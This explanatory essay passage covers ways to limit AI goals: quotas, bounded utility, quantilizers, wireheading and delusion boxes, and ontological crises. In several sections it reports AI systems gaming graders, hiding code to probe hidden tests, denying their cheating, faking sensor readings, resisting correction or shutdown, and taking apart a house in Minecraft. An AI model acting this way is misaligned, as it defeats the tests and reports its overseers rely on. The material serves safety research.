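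Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, made the same point in a talk at Google using a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. A broom that is 99.9% sure of success would keep fetching water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim, even though the task seems to have an end. Soares finds two mistakes in Mickey's instructions. Mickey scores the broom only on whether the cauldron is full, which leaves out everything else he cares about, and he has it maximize the *expected* score, which makes a limited task open-ended. Soares adds that a system with a limited overall task may still have parts that maximize something without limit, such as a subprogram for saving memory.

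A quota reduces how much the machine stands to lose from being switched off. If people switch it off after it has made the million clips, the clips remain, so it would lose at most the last millionth of its score. If resisting would put the clips at even slightly greater risk, the machine does better to accept shutdown. The quota therefore restrains the machine only if it might lose a fight with the people trying to switch it off.

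If the order is for *exactly* a million clips, the machine has no reason to make spares, but it still has a reason to keep counting. An exact target makes much less sense for an amount of iron crystal, because if a billionth of a gram rusts, 11 trillion atoms stop counting as crystal. The wording also matters for clips. If the rule counts every paperclip in existence instead of those the machine has made, the machine has to destroy most of the world's paperclips to get down to a million.

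### A ceiling on the score

An author could instead make each clip count for less than the one before, so that the score approaches a ceiling:

$$U = \frac{N}{N + N_0}$$

With $N_0$ set at 1 million, a million clips score 0.5, 3 million score 0.75, and no number of clips reaches 1. The iron version uses mass in place of $N$.

When outcomes are certain, this *bounded* utility function ranks them exactly as the linear one does, because more clips still score higher. But it makes the machine less willing to gamble. In the factory example at the start, the linear maximizer gave up a guaranteed million clips for a 50% chance of 3 million. Under the bounded function, keeping the factory scores 0.5 and rebuilding scores 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so the machine keeps it. *Superintelligence 12* mentions risk-averse preferences like these as one way to make ambitious investments less attractive.

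How well such caution protects people depends on how much they threaten the machine's clips. Suppose the machine has 999 million clips, which score 0.999. A successful attack on humanity would raise its score almost to 1, but it would lose every clip if the attack failed. If people are harmless, it should attack only if the chance of success is above 99.9%. But if people have a 1% chance of destroying its stock, leaving them alone scores about 0.989 on average, while an attack with a 99% chance of success scores about 0.990, so the same caution leads the machine to attack.

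### In this room, by Friday

A goal with a spatial limit counts only what is in a certain place. A room of 50 cubic metres holds about 394 tonnes of solid iron, and an iron maximizer confined to it would fill it. The same room holds at most 640 million clips made from the standard 10 cm of wire. If the rule sets no minimum size, the maximizer would favour the smallest object that counts as a clip, leading to about 4 × 10²⁴ clips of a million atoms each. The goal should also give the room's coordinates, since a machine that could extend the walls could otherwise enlarge the room.

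The limit applies to the product but not to the means of making it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent whose goal can be broken down by region of the universe. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there changes its score, but it may still act there to get resources for use elsewhere. The paper defines a "cheap lunch" as a plan that needs some resources to start but returns them all and produces more, as solar panels do with energy. It proves that adding a cheap lunch in a region where the agent would otherwise have done nothing useful never lowers the agent's score, provided the resources the plan needs were idle.

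An agent whose goal is limited to "in this room" is indifferent to the world outside, so it can use that world for power, metal and defence. In this model, people are safe only if the utility function assigns value to the state of the region they live in, and even that may not be enough if their resources are worth more elsewhere.

An instruction not to disturb the world is harder to write down than an instruction to make ten paperclips. One reader of *Superintelligence 12* suggested asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world", and argued that a machine too stupid to understand this couldn't understand "make 10 paperclips" either. But a narrow definition of "disturbing the world" would leave everything it omits unprotected, while a narrow definition of a paperclip is good enough. The machine also can't avoid every disturbance, because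 making even ten clips uses electricity and warms the air.

*Detect Goodhart and shut down*, an online essay, proposes keeping some of these requirements back as a test. In its coffee example, the planner is given only the goal of having hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes. A separate check then tests whether the plan would keep the building's energy use normal, avoid loud noises and leave the same number of people in the house. If the plan fails the check, something is wrong with the stated goal, and the machine shuts down. The idea comes from machine learning, where developers test a system on data they kept out of its training.

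The essay acknowledges that a planner that knows about the check will treat it as one more obstacle. It proposes a goal of the form "if the instructions are sound, follow them, otherwise shut down", and treats the soundness of the instructions as a fact the machine can discover but not influence. Commenters doubted that such a goal would be consistent. One also pointed out that a check based on how people expect a task to go would reject clever solutions along with harmful ones.

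A deadline is a more effective limit than a room. If the score depends only on the number of clips at midnight on Friday, the machine gains nothing from checking them on Saturday. Deadlines also rule out the largest projects. Taking the Earth apart needs as much energy as the Sun puts out in a week, so a machine that starts on Monday can't finish by Friday, even if it captures all of the Sun's output.

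A maximizer could still do plenty of damage in five days, but the kind of damage would depend on its goal. The iron maximizer would leave existing bridges and cars intact, because most of their iron is already crystalline, and would spend the time smelting ore. The clip maximizer would cut up the bridges and cars for wire. Neither goal gives any weight to the condition of the world after the five days end.

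The deadline has to be a specific date rather than "as soon as possible". Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and who would gain nothing by first taking over the world. After the delivery, however, the agent could keep confirming it forever. Some argue that a repeated order, such as ten million clips every year, would deter a takeover because a failed attempt would ruin the next year's production. But such an order also gives the machine a reason to secure its supplies for every future year.

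### Plans that are good enough

People rarely look for the best possible plan. The economist Herbert Simon called their usual method *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that is good enough. A satisficing machine could accept any plan $a$ for which

$$EU(a) \geq t$$

where $t$ is a threshold. With the quota's utility function and $t = 0.95$, a plan to buy a million clips from a wholesaler passes. For iron, a plan to buy a tonne of steel bars would do.

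A plan to convert the Earth also passes, and the rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the machine chooses. If it takes the first one it finds, the result depends on the order of its search. Building an expected utility maximizer to do the work would also pass, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls an obvious objection to satisficing. Choosing the plan that takes the least effort doesn't help, since building one powerful maximizer might take less effort than anything else.

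Readers of *Superintelligence 12* suggested limiting effort directly, for example by capping the energy or computing cycles the machine may use. A penalty for using materials would have a similar effect. If each kilogram used lowers utility by 10⁻¹⁰ units, a machine that is already 99.9999% sure it has made its million clips won't use more than another 10,000 kg to become surer. This prevents endless checking, as long as the penalty also covers everything the machine causes others to use. But it doesn't prevent actions that use little material and have large effects, such as making a deadly virus.

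### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more exact version of "good enough" in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A *quantilizer* begins with a source of plans that people trust, such as the plans a human engineer might carry out, each weighted by how likely the engineer is to choose it. It ranks these plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random, using the original weights. If $\gamma(a)$ is the probability of plan $a$ in the source, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

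$$P_q(a) = \begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

apart from an adjustment for plans that fall on the boundary. With $q = 1$ it simply imitates the source, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer over the source's plans.

No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the source. So if $c(a)$ is the harm a plan does, and harm is never negative,

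$$E_q[c] = \sum_a P_q(a)\,c(a) \leq \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the source, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. MIRI adds that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. Since no plan may become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the source, the most useful strategy raises the probability of the best plans to that limit and drops the others.

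Suppose there are a million equally likely plans for making paperclips, and one ends in catastrophe. An agent that imitates the source picks a plan at random, so its risk is one in a million. A maximizer is certain to choose the catastrophic plan if that plan makes the most clips. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks at random from the best 10,000 plans, so its risk is one in 10,000 if the catastrophic plan is among them and zero if it isn't.

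The source of the plans also compensates for some flaws in the definition. Engineers rarely plan to make clips out of a few hundred atoms, so a quantilizer that defined clips by shape alone would probably make ordinary clips, or at worst the smallest size that factories sell. If asked for iron, it would choose something like a large steelworks instead of thirty artificial moons.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That slightly understates its practicality, because it can be approximated easily by drawing 100 plans from the source and carrying out the best one. A plan is at most 100 times as likely to appear in 100 draws as in one, so the same bound holds. Finding a trustworthy source is the difficult part.

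### What the guarantee leaves out

A one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe is too high for a machine that people use every day. After 10,000 independent uses at that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. The one-in-a-million starting figure also needs evidence, and nobody can measure such a rare risk by watching a few thousand plans.

The guarantee weakens further when a machine quantilizes each decision separately. With three steps and $q = 0.01$, a harmful combination of steps can become 100³ (one million) times as likely as in the source. If its starting risk was one in a million, the guarantee no longer rules out certain disaster. Taylor gives the example of a program that decides every minute whether to buy or sell a share. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. Each choice looks ordinary,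 but together they could encode a hostile AI.

The guarantee also assumes that what the utility function leaves out can only be bad. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, examines this assumption by writing the true value of a plan as $U + I$, where $U$ is the stated goal and $I$ is everything the author forgot. If $I$ is never positive, and the source's plans lose at most $k$ on average through it, the quantilizer is sure of at least

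$$E_q[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

Suppose that the source's plans for a paperclip order are equally likely to yield any number of clips from zero to a million, and that their hidden harm is, on average, as bad as losing 1,000 clips.

| Fraction kept, $q$ | Expected clips | Greatest expected hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 500,000 | 1,000 | 499,000 |
| 0.1 | 950,000 | 10,000 | 940,000 |
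| 0.045 | 977,500 | 22,200 | 955,300 |
| 0.01 | 995,000 | 100,000 | 895,000 |
| 0.001 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 | −500 |

Selecting more strictly helps until $q$ reaches about 0.045, after which the possible harm grows faster than the number of clips. But the author can find this point only by knowing $k$, the average size of the harms they forgot to include.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) make a related argument about general-purpose AI in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. They argue that strong optimization of an imperfect objective is liable to turn harmful, that developers can't locate the turning point in advance, and that optimization itself must therefore be limited. The table supports a limit, but it also shows why no one can use their argument to decide where to set it.

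Carey finds that other methods do better under other assumptions. If hidden losses have a known maximum, plain maximization may offer the better guarantee. If hidden effects can be enormously good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee, because the good and bad effects of the source's plans may cancel out on average, while a quantilizer that selects for paperclips could keep the bad effects and lose the good ones. Carey thinks this last case is the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, and leaves open whether quantilizers suit any important narrower tasks.

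A satisficer might build a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer won't do this if such a plan would be bizarre in the source it draws plans from. In 2015 that was a safe assumption about human engineers. Today an engineer with a large order to fill might well hand the job to the most capable AI agent available. Such plans would no longer be rare in the source, and they would be especially common among the plans that promise the most clips.

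### Keeping a quantity within a range

The limits so far all assume that more is better up to some point. With a thermostat, a room that is too hot is as much a failure as one that is too cold. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, credits the cyberneticist Ross Ashby with showing that reaching a goal generally means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits, not pushing one of them as high as possible. Living things do this with temperature and blood sugar, and biologists call it homeostasis.

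A range for paperclips could have the utility function

$$U = -\max(0,\ |N - N^*| - w)$$

where $N^*$ is the target and $w$ is the permitted deviation. With a target of a million and a deviation of 100,000, the machine loses nothing between 900,000 and 1.1 million clips and melts any beyond that. The same rule suits iron much better than an exact quota, since a range of 900 to 1,100 tonnes makes a speck of rust irrelevant.

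Setting a target range for the number of paperclips removes the reason to pile them up, but a maximizer would still maximize the *probability* of staying within the range. If the goal lasts indefinitely, the machine has reason to build reserve factories, secure its power supply and protect against disturbances, including people who take clips from the shelf.

Ashby's point about *many* variables is more promising. Someone writing a goal could add ranges for the oxygen in the air, the temperature of the oceans and the size of the human population, and each addition would rule out many disasters. Heylighen doubts that anyone could complete the list, because interacting variables produce more combinations than any computer could evaluate. He concludes that a realistic utility function is uncomputable and that the usual argument for convergent instrumental goals therefore fails. This conclusion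 goes too far, because a machine with a crude goal needs only a rough model of the world to work out that more metal would help it achieve that goal, just as a chess program can find strong moves without evaluating every position.

### Whether language models keep a balance

Today's language models don't have utility functions that anyone wrote down, but someone can describe a range to them and test whether they stay within it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on four simple simulations. Each model went through each simulation ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step it saw the full history and a separate score for each objective, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

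| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest a crop that regrows faster when more of it remains | Claude took too much, GPT took too little |
| One range | Keep one level near its target despite random changes | Both mostly succeeded |
| Two ranges | Do the same for two independent levels | Both sometimes pushed one level far past its target |
| Two growing totals | Divide up to ten units per step, with diminishing returns for each total | Both often put everything into one total |

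The failures usually began after a period of sensible behaviour. In one run with two ranges, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their target of 100 for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second level although it was already high enough. By the end, that level was 227 above its target. In another run, the model raised its dose from 15 to 325, five units at a time with a few interruptions, and finished almost 11,000 above the target. Its last large dose earned a reward of 325 and a penalty of more than 100,000.

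The task with two growing totals produced similar results. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first total at every step from the eleventh onwards. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154, when an even split would have given 615 each. On the last step, it gained less than one point for harvesting and lost 460 for imbalance. A hint that balance was beneficial improved performance but did not prevent such failures.

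The numbers fit Pihlakas and Kuriakose's description of the failures as resembling runaway optimizers, but an actual maximizer of these rewards would have stopped, because the penalties far outweighed the gains. They also suggest that the models may have continued the pattern of their recent answers instead of responding to the scores, which seems to fit better. That would also explain the run in which GPT-4o mini harvested two, three and four units in rotation while the crop stood at its maximum. It could have taken five at every step without reducing the crop, so in that case the repetition led it to harvest too little.

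The study is also limited as evidence about current systems. It gives examples of failures but no failure rates, and some runs went well from start to finish. The February 2026 version still covers only the same two models, both released in 2024 and far weaker than today's models at long tasks.

In the comments on *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, the essay's author suggested that language models might partly quantilize by default, because they tend towards normal behaviour. Another commenter replied that a Claude Sonnet model playing Minecraft had taken apart somebody's house when asked to collect wood. Human players sometimes do that too, so a quantilizer that learned from them could do the same.

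## Making the goal about matter and not about a sensor reading

The utility functions so far have used the number of paperclips or the mass of iron crystal as if the machine had direct access to these quantities. A real machine has only its sensors, so the easiest way to give it either goal is to attach a measuring device and reward the machine for the reading. For paperclips, the device could be a camera above a bin and a program that counts the clips in the picture. For iron, it could be a scale for the mass and an X-ray instrument for the crystal form, since an ordinary camera can't show how atoms are arranged.

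A capable machine can raise either reading without making anything. It can hang a photograph of a full bin in front of the camera, or leave one good crystal in the X-ray beam and press down on the scale. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a button that stimulated their brains' pleasure centres and forgot to eat or sleep. The two machines then have the same goal, a high sensor reading, and neither maximizes the amount of anything made of iron.

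A rule against covering the camera would not help much, because the machine could build a helper to cover it or paint a million clips on the bottom of the bin. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward mechanism would work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper.

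### AIXI and its explanations

The problem is easiest to see in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power that maximizes a reward signal. In each cycle $k$, it takes an action $a_k$ and then receives an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. The last cycle is $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing actions in one line:

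$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,T(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easier to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might explain the agent's inputs, and $T$ is a universal computer that runs it. AIXI keeps only the programs that, given its past actions, output exactly the observations and rewards it has received. A program's length in bits is $\ell(q)$, and each extra bit halves its weight, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The square brackets contain the total reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over what might happen next and assume that the agent will choose the best action at each later step.

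No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI serves as a theoretical upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment.

AIXI's formula doesn't refer to paperclips. If the reward comes from the camera above the bin, a program that models the camera correctly will predict that either more clips or a photograph of clips will raise the reading. Better predictions therefore make AIXI more likely to discover that it can use a photograph.

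### Why AIXI can't count diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why it doesn't work to replace the rewards in AIXI's formula with the number of diamonds. AIXI's programs have to predict its inputs, but nothing else about them is fixed. If AIXI has a webcam, a program's *output* has to match the bits from the webcam, so we know what the output means, but we don't know what anything inside the program means. One program might contain a model of the world that is accurate down to the atom, but there is no general rule for finding that model, working out its format and counting the diamonds in it.

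In one of Arbital's examples, a program predicts AIXI's inputs well by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, then getting that civilization to make the predictions. To count the diamonds around AIXI, a utility function would have to find the civilization, decode its thoughts, and identify its concept of diamond, if it had one. Even then, the count would be available only if the civilization had already worked it out.

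Iron's main advantage was that iron crystal had a short definition, which needed only the positions of nuclei. But AIXI's programs don't come with a list of nuclei, so the definition can't be applied to them. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of the product doesn't work either, since it could build another machine to seize the webcam and show it pictures.

Later work has given AIXI a wider choice of goals without removing this difficulty. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to general utility functions, partly because safety might require a goal that the user can specify. But these functions assign values to histories of actions and inputs, so the person writing the goal would still have to calculate the number of clips from what the machine did and saw. Everitt and colleagues point out that a suitable function of the history exists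 whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can give reward only while the agent follows that policy, but a person who already knew such a policy could program it into the machine directly.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau generalized the photograph in front of the camera into a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At every step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, and the box uses the program to rewrite whatever the world sends back. At first, the box changes nothing. Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of agent, all modeled on AIXI, would use the box.

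| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its input | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Inputs showing that a goal has been reached, the sooner the better | Produces those inputs itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next input correctly | Makes its inputs easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many explanations of its inputs as possible | Avoids constant use |

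For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument takes a few lines. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since it yields a reward of 1 if the box is real. Honest work is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even on the generous assumption that it earns the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

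$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. The goal-seeking agent needs far less evidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If it can fake success in 5 steps and real success takes 20, it uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-15}$, or about one in 33,000.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it learns most from inputs it didn't expect, and it can't learn much about the world from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau argue this only for a version that already knows its true environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly. This design doesn't help someone who wants paperclips, since the agent's only goal is to learn.

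Hutter compared hacking one's reward system to taking drugs, and thought that AIXI would probably not do it because it would then die and lose its long-term reward. Ring and Orseau had already noted that, unlike a human drug user, the agent can fix its reward at the maximum and leave the rest of its input alone, so it can still reason and observe its surroundings. They also argue that, under simplified conditions, if the world can rewrite the agent's code, the best strategy for a reward agent with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact.

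A machine that fools its own counter could therefore still be dangerous. It wouldn't need the Earth's iron to make paperclips, but it would have reason to guard its photograph and its power supply against anyone who wanted it to go back to work. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests the danger may be smaller, because such an agent doesn't model itself, so it can't protect or improve its hardware and may never become superintelligent. That may be true of agents built like AIXI, but it would be unwise to assume that every reward-driven machine has the same limitation.

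### Counting the clips in the model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) bases its fix on how people avoid this problem. Hibbard writes that he can't see his dogs but is confident they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges that they are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs in his mental model of the world, not about the sight of them, so he doesn't want to fool himself about how they are.

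A machine could likewise learn a model of its environment and calculate utility from the model. Let $h$ be the history of its actions and inputs. The reward agent's utility is the latest reward in that history:

$$u(h) = r_{|h|}$$

The model-based agent uses

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Here $q$ is the model the agent has learned, and each $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states. Each history is in effect a detailed account of what has been happening in the world. For a paperclip goal, $u_q(h,z)$ is the number of clips in that account. The agent weights each account by its probability, given everything the agent has done and seen.

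Suppose a machine has ten hours and can make 1,000 clips an hour. Hanging a photograph of a million clips in front of its camera takes an hour. With the camera covered, the machine can't detect wire jams, so it predicts that it will lose a fifth of its remaining output.

| Plan | Final camera reading | Expected clips in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Work for ten hours | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hang up the photograph, then work | 1,000,000 | 7,200 |
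| Hang up the photograph, then stop | 1,000,000 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for the final reading hangs up the photograph and gets the same reward whether or not it makes any clips afterwards. The model-based agent works for ten hours instead. If it hung up the photograph, its history would include that act, so its model would attribute the million clips in the picture to the photograph and assign almost no probability to the bin really containing them.

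Hibbard uses a simple example to show why an agent benefits from an unobstructed view of its environment. The agent can see a switch that keeps each setting for four steps before the next is chosen at random, and it scores a point each time it correctly predicts the setting at the next step. By watching the switch, it can predict three of every four settings with certainty and guess the fourth correctly half the time, for an average of 0.875 points per step. If it uses a delusion box to choose what it sees, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5.

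His evidence is two small examples like this one, and he acknowledges that he hasn't proved the result for a broad class of agents. He also notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world doesn't need to keep observing it. Such an agent would neither gain nor lose anything by covering the camera.

### Judging the future by the present goal

The machine could also leave the camera alone and tamper with the counting rule, for example by replacing it with one that always returns a billion. The remedy is to judge every future by the rule in force now. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs, and cite Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* among the later versions. They write it as a change to one subscript. An ordinary reward agent at time $k$ maximizes the expected value of

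$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the reward rule in force at that time. The repaired agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

In the first formula, the agent can raise the total by changing the future rule $\Theta_t$. The second formula scores every future state with the present rule $\Theta_k$, which the agent can no longer change, so a world with no clips scores zero whatever score a later rule would give it.

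Everitt and colleagues test the idea on a small grid where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. By mistake, the agent starts with a rule that rewards rocks. A user standing in the grid will correct the rule if the agent passes, and the agent can also reach two switches that change the rule directly. An ordinary reward agent sets the switches so that both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collects everything. A second agent uses its current rule to choose actions and predicts that a new rule would change its later actions, so it leaves the switches alone, avoids the user and collects rocks. A third agent also uses its current rule, but plans as if that rule will control all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

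The second agent judges by its present rule, which removes the motive to cheat but also makes it resist correction, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The third agent avoids this resistance by planning on a false assumption about its own future.

### What the repair assumes

Model-based utility works only if someone can identify the paperclips in the model. In Hibbard's approach, designers write specifications, such as descriptions, images or tables of numbers, and the machine matches them to structures in the model it learns. He assumes that methods for this matching exist, and thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write suitable specifications. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) acknowledges a similar difficulty for an agent that values states of the world according to a utility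 function u: "the problem, of course, is how to specify u".

A false match would be worse than none. Suppose the author identifies the clips by showing the machine 10,000 bins with the correct count for each. If the camera worked every time, both the number of clips in the bin and the number the camera reports fit all the examples perfectly. If the matching picks the camera's number, the machine will hang up the photograph after all, even though it calculates utility from its model and the model represents the bin as empty. Examples with a covered camera would distinguish the two quantities, but the author would have to think of every other way the count and the reading can differ.

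*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on Hibbard's proposal, responds to the worry that the method needs an accurate model. It argues that agents with bad models will have simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true, but an accurate model doesn't solve the matching problem, because it represents the bin and the camera equally well.

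Everitt and colleagues describe two further problems. First, if the reward rule misreads some of the agent's beliefs, the agent can gain reward by bringing itself to hold those beliefs. Second, training a model only to predict observations does not reward it for representing clips that no possible observation would reveal. Even a correct match may not last, because the machine may later change how its model describes the world.

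### Language models that satisfy the grader

Developers train many language models on tasks with an automatic grader, such as a set of software tests, and reward them for passing. The grader plays the same role as the camera above the bin. The models receive no reward later, when they work for users.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tried to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task forbade. The detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

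METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gave about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considered neither figure reliable because the model had passed so many tests without doing the work that its passes no longer showed what it could do.

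*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested older models on text versions of small grid games. In one game, which closely resembles a delusion box, the player can either water tomatoes or step on a square that makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points on the visible score but only 3.41 for tomatoes it had actually watered. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The models weren't told that the aim was to water tomatoes, which makes the gap in GPT-5-mini's scores weaker evidence of cheating. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the games' visible rewards. The visible scores rose, but performance on the intended task didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

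These models behave more like an agent rewarded for the reading than one whose goal is working software. An agent with that goal would run the tests to find mistakes and would gain nothing from stealing the answers. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that models' attempts to recover an existing answer were concentrated on the hardest programming problems, which also fits an agent rewarded for the reading. Ring and Orseau's formula predicts this, because an agent that expects 0.95 from honest work may wait until it is 95% sure that a shortcut exists, while one that expects 0.1 needs to be only 53% sure.

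The resemblance may be superficial. Gui had removed every copy of the answer, yet nearly all the models still searched for one, first in the project's history and eventually across the whole disk. He interprets this as a shortcut they learned in training environments where answers did leak. If so, they may be repeating what worked in training instead of calculating, as AIXI would, how to get the most reward. This is a separate question from what goal such training leaves in a model.

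How often models cheat also depends heavily on the model and the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cheating rate on it, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated.

To apply Hibbard's repair to these systems, developers would have to find whatever represents "this program works" inside the network and reward that instead of the test result. They have no reliable way to do this. Asking the model is easier, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* suggests that developers can't trust the answers. Models that had tried to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

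## Keeping the goal when the description of matter changes

Suppose the developers succeed in building a machine that counts the iron crystal in its model of the world instead of relying on instrument readings. As the machine keeps learning, it may replace that model with a more accurate one that contains no atoms. An agent's *ontology* is the kinds of things that make up its model of the world, such as atoms or quantum fields. An *ontological crisis* occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal is no longer defined.

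Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's goal is defined in terms of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor sharply defined, its new model may not include them. The agent can then no longer work out how well it is meeting its goal, even though the region's temperature has not changed.

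A goal about iron could have failed this way early in the twentieth century. Chemists then relied heavily on atomic weight to tell elements apart, and their value for iron was about 55.85. Suppose an author had told a machine to count atoms within 0.05 of that weight. The figure is an average over isotopes that nobody had yet discovered, and single atoms of stable iron weigh about 53.94, 55.93, 56.94 or 57.93. The machine would eventually have found that no atoms fit its goal.

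### An agent that believes only in atoms

Yudkowsky's Arbital article on the ontology identification problem describes AIXI-atomic, an agent that can't change its ontology. It is a version of AIXI that considers only simulated universes of classical atoms, as physicists imagined them before they knew about nuclei. Every simulation uses the same format, which lists each atom's element number and its neighbours. Carbon is type 6, so the utility function can search any simulated future for type 6 atoms with exactly four type 6 neighbours. An iron version would search for type 26 atoms with eight type 26 neighbours.

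The thought experiment generously assumes that programmers have patched the rules of classical physics to fit everything seen so far, including ordinary observations the original rules get wrong, such as the light from hot objects. It also assumes that the agent runs on a single indestructible computer and knows how to turn the simulated light falling on its webcam into the data it receives. The agent can therefore count diamonds directly, which ordinary AIXI can't do.

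Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because atoms have no parts in any universe it can consider. The simplest explanation left, though it seems absurd to us, is that an enormous computer built from classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the webcam shows.

On this theory, the carbon and iron around the agent are only data in the giant computer's memory. The agent therefore tries to maximize diamond, or iron crystal, in the imagined universe outside the computer. Yudkowsky doesn't predict what it would do, but it might look for ways to disturb the simulation, in case the operators responded by building more hardware out of the right element.

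He also compares AIXI-atomic to an agent that does believe in quarks but is indifferent to everything made from them. Let $q$ be the probability that this second agent gives to universes made of quarks, and let $k$ be the constant utility it assigns to all of them. Then

$$EU(a) = q\,k + (1-q)\,E[U \mid a,\ \text{basic atoms}]$$

The first term is the same for every action, so even if $q$ is 0.999999, the agent bases every decision on the remaining one-in-a-million chance. AIXI-atomic sets $q$ to zero and makes the same choices, so it behaves as if it cared only about carbon that has no smaller parts.

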